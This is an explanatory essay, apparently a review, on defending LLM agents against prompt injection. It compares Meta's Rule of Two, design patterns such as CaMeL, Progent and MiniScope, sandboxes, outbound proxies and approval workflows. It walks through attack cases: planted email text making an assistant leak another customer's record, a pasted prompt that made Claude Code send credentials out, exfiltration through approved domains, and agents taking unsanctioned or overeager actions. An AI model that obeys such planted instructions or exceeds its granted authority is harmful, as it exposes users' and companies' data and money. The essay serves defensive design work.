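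Meta's three properties were inspired by Willison's lethal trifecta, but they cover more than data theft because property C includes changes such as deletions and payments. Even an agent that only reads public email and issues refunds has all three, since its refund tool both accesses a sensitive system and changes something in it.

Meta applies the rule to a personal email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. Its developer can remove A by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment without real data. The developer can also limit C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Each change stops the theft of the inbox, but an assistant without real data is useless, and one limited to trusted senders can't handle mail from anyone new.

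The Rule of Two restricts combinations of abilities, so an agent can satisfy it without being narrow. In another of Meta's examples, a coding agent writes and runs code across a company's internal systems with few human checks. A filter admits only data from authors the company trusts, so the agent has B and C but not A. An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then open internal files after its outbound communication has been permanently switched off.

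Meta's rule counts an agent's properties within one session, so it fails if shared memory carries planted instructions into later sessions, as happened in Leong's experiments. Meta warns that a user may approve a request without reading it, and that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. It also expects the rule to suit some useful agents badly, such as those that work in the background, where stopping for approval would be disruptive.

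### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain how to build agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. They believe general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while the agents and their defences rely on current language models. Better models and detectors may make attacks rarer, but the team doesn't expect them to rule attacks out. They compare prompt injection to the problem of manipulated images in image recognition, which researchers have worked on for more than a decade without solving.

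The six patterns forbid different things, but they all follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

In an action selector, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives their results, so text hidden in a file or database can't reach it.

In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. It sees the results, but they can't change which tools it calls. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to his boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add another step, although it can change what the email says. Code-then-execute is similar, but the model writes a short program instead of a list, as in the research system CaMeL.

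In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document. These copies must not use tools and may return only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. Suppose the task is to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A malicious file can be mistaken for an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files or send them to someone else.

In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed, the model that has tools never sees untrusted text. This privileged model delegates reading the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model might find an email address in the text and store it under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to request an email without seeing the address, and ordinary program code fills the address in.

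Context minimisation protects against a hostile user by removing the user's message before the model writes its answer. For example, a customer might ask for a quote on a car and add text meant to make the model offer a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The system then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes the quote without seeing the added text.

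The patterns do more than remove tools. One of the team's ten case studies is an assistant that organises a user's files. If it had a shell, an attacker could use a malicious file to make it run any code. The developer could limit it to finding and moving files, but an attacker could still use those two commands to copy sensitive files to a public network drive. A safer design gives each file to a separate model that can only answer yes or no or choose a category. At worst, the malicious file itself is then put in the wrong place. But some tasks can't be divided up this way.

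### A restricted version of the company assistant

The company's email assistant needs a pattern that protects against the person emailing it. The action selector fits, but plan-then-execute doesn't, because the model would base its plan on the stranger's email.

The company could allow four actions: send the status of the latest order, send instructions for a return, send a link to the account page, or pass the email to an employee. The model reads the email and returns only one of these four choices. Program code then looks up the customer by the sender's address, fills in a standard reply and sends it to the address in the company's records. The model never sees a customer record and writes no part of the reply.

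Suppose a planted instruction gives an attacker complete control of the model. The model can still only pick one of four actions, so the attacker gets their own order status or a standard letter. If they forge a customer's address, the reply goes to the real customer. They could annoy customers, flood the employees with messages or try to deceive the employee who reads the email, but they couldn't make the assistant send them another customer's record.

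An employee has to answer any question that the list doesn't cover, such as whether a customer's sofa will arrive before she moves house. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same drawback in their design for a furniture shop's chatbot, which would block legitimate requests that its developers had not foreseen. With so few actions available, a web form with four buttons might serve the company nearly as well.

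### What government agencies advised in 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA announced on 1 May 2026, recommends considering alternatives of this kind for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks that have little value. The guidance, from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, also advises organisations that do use agents to keep them to low-risk, non-sensitive work and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. On a strict reading, this would exclude the original email assistant, which could open any customer's record.

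The agencies also say that an agent should have access only to the resources and operations it needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Its credentials should expire when the job is complete, and it should not be able to change its own privileges. The agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, and explicit "do-not-do" rules. They also want the system to check permission at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission checked only at start-up.

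A hypothetical procurement agent illustrates the danger of broad permissions. To avoid friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when first deploying it. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's privileges. They can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

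This advice supports restriction but does not require every agent to keep one job permanently. The agencies recommend starting with limited access and extending it as the organisation gains experience, and they advise this caution until security practices, tests and standards mature. Temporary credentials and checks on every request would also suit a general platform that receives authority one task at a time.

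The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, separately gave similar advice. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, it told organisations to give agents the least access possible for the shortest time, and not to deploy an agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain. After several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions, the centre published interim advice on 20 August, with formal guidance to follow. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tightly controlled access among the centre's interim recommendations.

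Officials agree less about how much human oversight is practical. MeriTalk (2026) reports that at a conference in Washington on 21 October, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said agents should not inherit the access rights of the employees who use them. He doubted that agencies with shrinking resources could keep a person involved at every step, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection insisted that a person must always be involved. Their disagreement matters for Meta's rule, which allows an agent to have all three properties if someone reliably supervises it. An organisation that can't provide that supervision would have to remove one of the properties.

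## The case for securing a general platform instead

The restricted email assistant can't tell a customer whether her sofa will arrive before she moves house. To answer her, an agent would have to look up the order, read the carrier's tracking page, compare the delivery date with the moving date in her email and perhaps ask the warehouse to hurry. An agent with access to all of these systems could do this even if nobody had planned for the question. Supporters of general platforms think much of an agent's value comes from jobs like this, so they would keep the agent's abilities and add security controls.

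Okta, which sells identity and authorisation software, gives the example of an account manager who updates customer records, changes a project tracker, combines three spreadsheets, compares calendars and drafts follow-up emails. It counts 28 steps across five applications, which an agent could carry out from one request. An agent restricted to one system would be "safe but useless" in Okta's view, because it would only recreate a single-purpose app. Okta also concedes that the boundaries between applications limit the damage from break-ins. A thief with a stolen sales login can't open the payroll system, but an agent with access to both removes that protection.

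Okta says it tested this trade-off with 10,000 simulated attack runs on several types of agent. It concludes that broad agents can do real work but are vulnerable, while agents that nobody can exploit resemble ordinary applications. The article charts the results but gives no success rates in its text, and it doesn't describe the models, the attacks, each agent's tools or how Okta scored usefulness.

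With 10,000 runs, the random error on an overall success rate would be about one percentage point, but that doesn't show that the simulated agents resembled real ones. If Okta measured usefulness by the number of services an agent could reach, the trade-off would be partly built into the test. The article also presents Okta's own type of product as the solution to the trade-off. The simulation therefore adds little to the earlier argument.

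### OpenClaw Enterprise

On 29 September 2026, the foundation behind OpenClaw announced a platform based on this view. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default, and asks how to deploy powerful agents safely "without nerfing their capabilities". Red Hat, a software company that helps develop the new platform, sees OpenClaw's value in its ability to keep working on its own and act for its user through integrations.

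OpenClaw Enterprise is a control plane (central software for managing many agents). Several teams can share one installation while their agents and data stay separate. The organisation runs it on its own infrastructure and can replace the model, harness or sandbox with another supplier's. The control plane also keeps an unalterable log of every tool call, decision and outside interaction, according to Goodtech's *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026).

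Lin lists four protections: hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted workloads, sandboxes, reviews by language models, and fine-grained permissions. OpenClaw's documentation explains why the boundaries matter. Running the whole application in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, protects the real computer but leaves the agent's shell beside its credentials and its connections to messaging channels. OpenClaw can instead keep a trusted gateway separate from the place where commands run, but an administrator has to turn on sandboxing, which is off by default.

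OpenAI started OpenClaw Enterprise and donated it to the foundation, and both OpenAI and Red Hat are piloting it internally. OpenAI's agent, Androidclaw, has access to chat channels, code and logs. RJ Marsan of OpenAI says it can trace a vague complaint about a glitch, write a fix and merge it. His account is a testimonial from the organisation that started the project, and it includes no failure rate.

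Lin considers the platform ready for internal pilots. He promises version 1.0 later in 2026 and, "in the coming weeks", a reference architecture showing how the protections work together. Neither seems to have appeared by early October. Red Hat is working with NVIDIA on a separate reference architecture for OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software. The code for OpenClaw Enterprise is already public, but the announcement doesn't explain which protection would stop an attack made up entirely of permitted actions.

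### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach while it runs. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an injection that does little harm in a tightly sandboxed agent with narrow tools could cause data theft in an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials. If the company's email assistant has a shell but its sandbox contains only the current email and its attachments, a planted instruction can't make the shell open any other file.

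Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a sandbox of this kind for Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user has selected. An attacker who gains control of the agent can still damage that folder, and can reach further if the user has connected outside services.

Isolation also has drawbacks. Security software on the user's computer could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which worried customers who rely on such monitoring. Anthropic lets them collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. At first the entire agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside and left only code execution inside.

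### Limits on outbound connections

An outbound limit sends all of an agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that passes on only requests to approved destinations. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, calls this the strongest control against prompt injection. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and wrote the guide for people in similar posts. He reasons that an attacker who takes over an agent still has to get the data out, and can't if the agent can reach only destinations the company chose.

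A limit on outbound connections can work even when the attacker has deceived the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a plausible email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude Code to send the employee's credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. The model's defences depend on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking unapproved destinations would have stopped the transfer no matter who asked for it.

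Clinton's reasoning fails if the attacker can collect the data at an approved destination. Cowork must connect to Anthropic's servers to work, so its proxy allowed those connections. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Cowork upload the user's other files to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination gives the agent access to every function available there, and changed the proxy to accept only requests carrying the session's own token.

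Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar flaw, known as EchoLeak. According to Okta, an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant collect company files and send them out through trusted Microsoft domains, without the user clicking on anything. The assistant had permission for each step. Microsoft patched the flaw in June 2025, before any mass exploitation.

This problem is harder to solve for the company's email assistant. The assistant needs to connect only to the customer database and the company's mail server, so the company blocks all other connections. An attacker who is also a customer emails the company from her own address. Instructions planted in her email make the assistant look up another customer's record and include it in the reply. The proxy allows the reply through because it uses an ordinary connection to the mail server.

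The company could add a rule that replies may go only to the sender, and only if the sender's address is in the customer database. The attacker passes both checks. The record she steals travels by the same route and to the same address as an honest answer to her own question. Because only the contents differ, a list of allowed destinations can't block one without blocking the other.

The company could prevent this theft by limiting the database connection to the sender's record, as supporters of narrow agents recommend. It could also have someone check each reply. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that a support agent with access to customer email and records have no open outbound path and send its replies through a channel that someone controls.

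### Credentials the agent never sees

Many platforms keep passwords and access keys out of the agent's environment. When the agent calls an outside service, a proxy adds the key to the outgoing request. Clinton explains that in Cowork's remote sessions, the keys for connected services never enter the sandbox, so nobody can steal them from it.

Hiding the key doesn't stop an attacker from misusing it through the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. Thakker warns that a proxy which adds credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy. If agents share one key, they also look identical in the logs. He recommends giving each agent its own identity and permissions, and limiting where the proxy sends requests.

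### Human approval and approval fatigue

The company could require a person to approve every risky action, but people may start approving requests by habit. Claude Code originally asked its user before writing files, running commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and says that people paid less attention as the requests mounted. It then introduced a sandbox where the agent could do most things without asking, which cut requests by 84%.

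The 93% approval rate doesn't show how often users made mistakes. Most commands in everyday programming are harmless, so users may have been right to approve nearly all of them. Researchers could measure fatigue directly by mixing known harmful requests into ordinary work and testing whether people approve more of them as the day goes on. Anthropic reports no such test. The Frontier Model Forum lists the effect of user fatigue as an open research question, though it warns that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

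Anthropic also found that experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They may have supervised by watching for trouble rather than checking each step, which works only if they notice the trouble in time.

Approval also requires knowledge the user may not have. A programmer can usually judge whether a shell command is dangerous, but many office workers can't, which is why Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary. An employee who approves the email assistant's replies has a different problem, which is noticing that the stolen record in a polite, well-written message belongs to someone else. The approval screen could display the names of the sender and the record's owner side by side, but software that can compare the two names can also block the reply without anyone's approval.

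A company can reduce reviewers' fatigue by requiring approval only for the most consequential step. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to technical failures. It could read system logs, post in the company's chat service and draft documents. In November 2025, Anthropic gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During one failure, the agent found the cause before anyone had arrived and asked a second agent over chat to write a fix. A person reviewed the new code before it went into use.

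Clinton takes this as evidence that controls can hold even when an agent does something unexpected. No attacker was involved, but the single review did cover a route that nobody had planned. The case also shows that an agent can bring about more than its list of tools suggests, because the first agent had no tool for changing code.

On some platforms, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of a person. The Frontier Model Forum supports using such reviewers alongside fixed rules, because fixed rules alone may not balance security and usefulness well. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the reviewer blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. At those rates, if an agent issued 10,000 commands and ten were overeager, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten and wrongly block about 40 harmless commands.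 The miss rate could be higher for commands an attacker designed to look harmless.

A fixed rule can catch some of the reviewer's mistakes. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a test in which attacking agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository over twelve sessions. The AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that would have granted that access. OpenShell's own check then rejected the proposal, and the attackers never changed the repository. However, NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the forbidden outcome was easy to define in code. It would be harder to write a rule that determines whether a reply to a customer contains more than it should.

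### Logging and shutdown

Logs help a company detect an attack and find out what happened, but they don't prevent it. Clinton recommends sending a record of each agent's actions to the system the security team already uses to investigate incidents, and making the agent's actions distinguishable from the employee's. But Anthropic notes that after planted text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

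The email assistant looks up records and sends replies all day, so investigators would have to check each record against the person who received it. Thakker suggests rehearsing this kind of attack. In his exercise, a support agent reads a ticket with hidden instructions and then leaks other customers' records in its replies, a few at a time, for a week. The staff receive one clue at a time and have to decide whether they can stop the agent without shutting down customer support.

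Stopping an agent or cutting off its access limits further damage. Cowork has a single switch that disconnects every user's outside services, even in sessions already under way. Administrators can also cut off one group or block changes through one service. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), NVIDIA's Sentry watchdog runs on separate hardware between the agent and its model, and can isolate and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary.

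A switch helps only if a person or program uses it in time. In the costliest agent incident Thakker had seen that year, agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud computing in about 36 hours. A slow leak of customer records would not produce such a large bill and might go unnoticed for weeks.

Shutting down an agent doesn't unsend emails it has already sent, and an instruction stored in its memory, as in Leong's experiments, can take effect again when the agent restarts. Thakker therefore advises Help Net Security's readers to revoke the agent's credentials and also clean everything it could write to.

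### Whether refusal drives staff to unsanctioned tools

Supporters of general platforms also argue that a ban may not keep agents out of the company. Clinton warns that employees who can't get approval for an agent will use one anyway, where the security team can't monitor it and generally can't turn it off. For instance, an employee might connect a personal agent to her work email. The company would then face the risks of a broad agent without any of the controls described above.

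Clinton recommends that security chiefs look for conditions under which they could approve an agent. He asks what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether the security team can see its actions. Anthropic starts with a small group of users, monitors the records and then widens access.

He gives no figures on how many employees turn to unsanctioned agents after a refusal, and his employer sells agents. Still, this behavior is plausible, so a company has reason to compare an approved agent with what employees would otherwise use, as well as with no agent at all.

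This is a stronger argument against banning agents than against narrow ones. Employees who have a narrow agent that does what they need may have little reason to look for another. In one of Clinton's examples, compliance staff who were not engineers used an internal platform to build agents for jobs such as answering security questionnaires, and the security team could see those agents. Clinton says people evade security because the approved route is slow, so a company might prevent much of the evasion by approving narrow agents faster.

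### One platform or many small agents

Another argument for a general platform is that it is easier to maintain. Suppose 30 departments each build a narrow agent on different software. The company then has to update 30 harnesses, manage 30 sets of credentials and read 30 kinds of log. If the departments shared one platform, the security team could fix a flaw once, search one set of logs and use one off switch.

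Claude Code shows how a central fix can work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. It fixed all three by making the program wait for the user's consent before processing the folder's settings. If several companies had written their own coding agents with the same mistake, each would have had to find and fix it separately.

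One mistake in a shared platform's permission checks could also expose all 30 departments at once, so an attacker would have more reason to look for it. Anthropic found that long-established components in its products, such as the software that runs virtual machines, held up well, while the code it had written around them failed. New control planes such as OpenClaw Enterprise contain a lot of new code, so they could have the same weakness until more people have tested them. Neither Lin nor Clinton compares the number of incidents, or the time needed to fix a flaw, under the two arrangements.

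The maintenance argument also holds even if no agent has broad authority. The 30 departments could run 30 narrow agents on one platform, each with only the tools for its own job. Clinton himself recommends giving an agent the narrowest capability that completes its task. If a company fears that an agent will delete its main database, he advises removing the delete action from the agent's tools.

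## The case for granting authority task by task

The 30 narrow agents on that shared platform would each keep the same tools all day, whether or not the current job needed them. In a third approach, the platform has many tools but gives the agent only those it needs for the current task, or even the current step. If an employee asks for a summary of an email, the agent can read mail but not send it. If she then asks for a reply, the agent gets the sending tool until the reply has gone out. The company keeps one general agent, and an attacker who plants text in an email has fewer tools to misuse.

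Working out what authority each task needs is difficult. Engineers can't write rules in advance for every request, and the agent's own model may already be following an attacker's text. Four research systems handle this in different ways: Risk-Aware Causal Gating, CaMeL, Progent and MiniScope.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes several levels of least privilege for agents. A system can limit which tools it shows the model, when the model may call them, what inputs they accept (such as a recipient or an amount), how much data they return, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. An agent allowed to send email only during the right task can still send it to the wrong person unless the system also limits the recipients.

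### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu propose hiding each risky tool until the task requires it and something trustworthy has authorised it. Engineers first write a contract for every tool, listing the facts the agent must have before using it, the facts the tool will establish, its cost and its risk level. For a risky tool, the contract also lists authorisation facts, such as "the recipient is confirmed".

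Read-only tools are low-risk. Tools that make reversible changes to the user's own things, such as drafting an email or moving a file, are medium-risk. Tools are high-risk if their effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders, or if they move money. When a tool's level is unclear, engineers choose the higher one.

Ordinary software then looks for a chain of tools that leads from the known facts to the user's goal. It gives each chain a score and picks the lowest:

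score = total cost + λ × total risk

In the experiments, each tool adds 1 to a chain's score, plus λ times its risk, which is 0, 1 or 4 for the three risk levels. The software picks the chain with the lowest score, so a higher λ makes it accept more steps to avoid risk. Suppose one chain reaches the goal in two steps, one low-risk and one high-risk, and another takes five low-risk steps. They score 2 + 4λ and 5. The software picks the first chain when λ is 0.5, because it scores 4, and the second when λ is 2, because the first then scores 10.

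The gate then checks the next tool in the chain. If that tool is risky and one of its authorisation facts is missing, the software hides it from the agent and instead shows a tool that can establish the missing fact, for instance by asking the user to confirm the recipient. If no trusted tool can do that, the software stops and asks for help.

One of the test tasks is to draft and send a reply to Dana's email about the budget. At the start, the agent knows only the folder and the sender's name, so it gets the search tool. Once it has found the message, it gets the reading tool. Reading the message also confirms the recipient. The agent then gets the drafting tool and finally the sending tool. If the user had asked only for a summary, the chain would have ended with the summary and the agent would never have received the sending tool.

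A weakness in this example is that the tool that brings in Dana's text also unlocks sending. Iyer and Suresh Babu argue that this is safe because the confirmation comes from verified metadata and not from the body of the email. But the model has already read the body when it fills in the address for the reply. If the body contains an instruction to send the reply to someone else, the gate doesn't help, and Iyer and Suresh Babu accept that their approach can't prevent bad inputs to an authorised tool. The metadata also doesn't help the company's email assistant when the attacker is the person who wrote in.

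### Results on 182 synthetic tasks

The test had about 100 tools for email, calendars and files. Of its 182 tasks, 102 were ordinary and 80 were designed to make a risky tool look useful before it was authorised. For the attacks, Iyer and Suresh Babu planted instructions in each of those 80 tasks, using three wordings, which gave 240 trials per method.

| Tools the agent sees | Medium- or high-risk tools per step | Injections that succeed | Tasks completed |
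|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| All tools it has the facts to use | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next tool in the shortest chain | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Gated tools, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Gated tools, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Keyword matching removed about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no injections. A request about an email matches the tool for sending email, whether or not the user wants to send anything. The attacker needs only that one tool, so hiding the others doesn't help much.

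With λ set too low, the gate blocked half of the tasks that needed authorisation, because the software chose a risky shortcut and the agent had no other route once the gate blocked it. No injection succeeded at either setting, so the low setting made the agent less useful but not less secure. The right setting depends on how much longer the safe chains are than the risky ones. A λ above 1.25 is enough when the safe chain is up to five steps longer than one with a single high-risk tool, but a company with longer tasks might need a higher value.

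The zero in the table follows from the design of the test. The agent was a simple program, not a language model, and it followed every planted instruction if the tool the attacker wanted was visible. The gate hides unauthorised tools, so the program could not call them. The 25% for the shortest chain also follows from the design, because 20 of the 80 special tasks contained a risky shortcut. These figures confirm that the software works as intended, but they don't show how often attacks would succeed in a real company.

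Iyer and Suresh Babu then repeated the comparison with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Each model made the injected call in 25% of trials with the shortest chain and in none with the gate. Such different models are unlikely to be equally easy to manipulate. The rates probably matched because the test forced a model to pick a tool wherever the hosting service allowed this, so a model that saw only the risky tool could hardly refuse.

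The protection also depends on attackers being unable to create authorisation facts. When the planted text could create one, injections succeeded in 25% of trials, the same rate as without the gate. A company would therefore have to check every contract to ensure that no tool can turn outside text into an authorisation. The authors wrote all the tasks, risk levels and attacks, and they consider the lack of a test on an independent benchmark the most important gap in their evidence.

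### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL deals with bad inputs more directly. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), having seen "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution in the previous two and a half years.

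The system combines two of the fixed design patterns described earlier, code-then-execute and the dual model. The privileged model writes its program in a simplified version of Python, and the quarantined model reads the untrusted text. As TechSpot explains, a secure interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from untrusted content. The interpreter can block a sensitive action or ask the user first.

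For Dana's email, the program might fetch her latest message, have the quarantined model write a reply, and send it to her address. As in plan-then-execute, a planted instruction could change the wording of the reply but not add a step. If the program took the recipient's address from the message body, the interpreter would treat the address as untrusted and could stop the email.

These checks on the origin of data are essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

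Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces task success. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. The figure is second-hand. Tallam and Miller work for a security company, and their reference for CaMeL gives the title of a different paper.

Later reruns of CaMeL found much lower completion rates. In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini completed 29.97% of AgentDojo's tasks without attacks, less than half as many as an agent without defences. No attack succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result, with CaMeL completing 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and none of 629 attacks succeeding. The paper's own system and Progent each completed 59 of the 97. Both reruns come from teams with a competing system, and the SecureClaw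 team had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test.

Part of the loss comes from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output before deciding how to use it, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write code for output it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, found that the planner needed a full description of each tool's output format to do reasonably well. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one, so a rerun that left them unchanged would make CaMeL look worse than it is. A company would have to write these descriptions for its own tools, but only once.

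The strictness of the rules also matters. Tallam and Miller say that many of CaMeL's failures come from treating all untrusted data as equally dangerous. They would let the agent read freely, ask the user to confirm changes to her own files if untrusted data is involved, and keep the full checks for actions such as payments and outgoing email. They don't report testing this version on AgentDojo.

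CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. In the exercise at Anthropic where an employee pasted in a malicious prompt, CaMeL's planner would have taken the attacker's text as the user's request. The company's email assistant has the same problem if it treats a customer's message as the request. Information can also leak without the agent sending it anywhere. If a program opens a web page once for every unit of a secret number, whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting visits.

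Several successors reportedly lose much less task success. AgentSys keeps the details of subtasks out of the main agent's memory, and its reported task success is slightly higher than with no defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a similar result for its own system, Randori, with near-perfect security. These results, like the low scores for CaMeL, come from the teams that built the competing systems.

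### Progent and MiniScope

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write the limits for each task. The model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the agent may make, including their allowed inputs. For example, it might allow Slack messages to only one person. Program code then checks every call against the list and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

The agent may learn something during the task that should change the list, so the model can propose updates. But by then the model may have read an attacker's text. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new list allows any call that the old one did not. If not, the new list takes effect at once. Otherwise someone has to approve it, so an attacker who fools the model still can't widen the list without approval.

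This moves part of the problem to the approver. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may cause Progent to loosen its rules when it updates them. The solver would detect the loosening, but a careless user might approve the change anyway, and Progent can be set to approve every change automatically.

Shi and colleagues used that automatic setting in their main tests to represent a user who approves everything. With GPT-4o, attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and task success did not drop. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first list and every expansion.

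The first list accounted for most of the drop in attack success, reducing it to 2.5% on AgentDojo without any updates. The low rate therefore depends mainly on a model's ability to guess from the request what the task will need, and much less on the solver's guarantee. The team points out that many requests in the benchmark state their goals clearly, which makes this guess easier.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases the limits on OAuth instead of having a model write them. OAuth is the standard behind the screens where a user lets one application access her account in another. Services such as Google already group their functions into OAuth permissions called scopes. MiniScope ranks one scope above another if the first allows everything the second does and more.

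With MiniScope, an agent submits a plan before acting. A solver finds the permission scopes that cover the plan while giving access to as few functions as possible, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any scopes she hasn't already granted. She can allow a scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. When commercial language models chose the scopes instead of the solver, they found the best set only 70–83% of the time.

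Even a solver can't always find a single best answer. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 functions can be reached by more than one route in the ranking. When two scopes both allow a call and neither contains the other, the choice between them depends on how the designers weight each scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether their best answer is unique.

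Scopes are also coarse. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to the latest email, which contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting it requires full access to the mailbox, so MiniScope asks the user for permission. The user refuses, which saves the email but also forces the agent to abandon the reply. An instruction to send the reply to a different address would have required only permission to send, which the user would expect to grant for a reply.

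*Beyond OAuth* (2026) tries to close this gap with permissions that specify both the action and its target, such as sending one particular email to one particular person. The paper reports that its system, PAuth, allowed every ordinary AgentDojo task and blocked every attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that a request can be too ambiguous to translate into exact permissions, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

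| System | Who sets the limits | When | What they restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | Engineers, in tool contracts | Before deployment; software applies them at each step | Which tools the agent sees |
| CaMeL | A planning model writes the program; developers write the rules for data | Program at the start of each task; rules before deployment | The sequence of calls and where data may go |
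| Progent | A language model; an approver for any expansion | At the start of each task, with updates as it runs | Tools and their inputs |
| MiniScope | The service's developers define scopes; a solver selects them and the user approves | Whenever a plan needs new permissions | Groups of functions |

The two systems that ask for approval during the task may differ a lot in how often they ask. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's updates needed approval. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The percentages count different things, and neither comes from real users. Still, someone who has to confirm more than half of her requests is likely to stop reading the prompts, as Anthropic suspected of Claude Code's users.

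### When the next step depends on untrusted text

An obvious objection to all four systems is that nobody can list what an open-ended task needs before it begins. Shi and colleagues themselves give an example in which a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs Slack, which the user's request didn't mention. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent sees both the real instruction and the planted one as text in an email that calls for a new tool.

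Risk-Aware Causal Gating can't begin, because it needs a defined goal before it can look for a chain of tools. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before anyone has read the email. It could write a program that runs whatever tools are named in the email, but this would give control to whoever wrote the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports this happening in a test where the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. With the data checks off, the planner wrote a loop that could run any tool named in the file, and two attacks succeeded.

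Progent can handle the task if the approver makes the right decisions. The approver should allow the summary and the Slack message, because the user asked the agent to follow Alice's email, and refuse to let the agent forward the inbox. This requires knowing which email led to each request. Even that knowledge wouldn't help if the planted instruction were in Alice's own email, perhaps in a passage Alice had copied from elsewhere.

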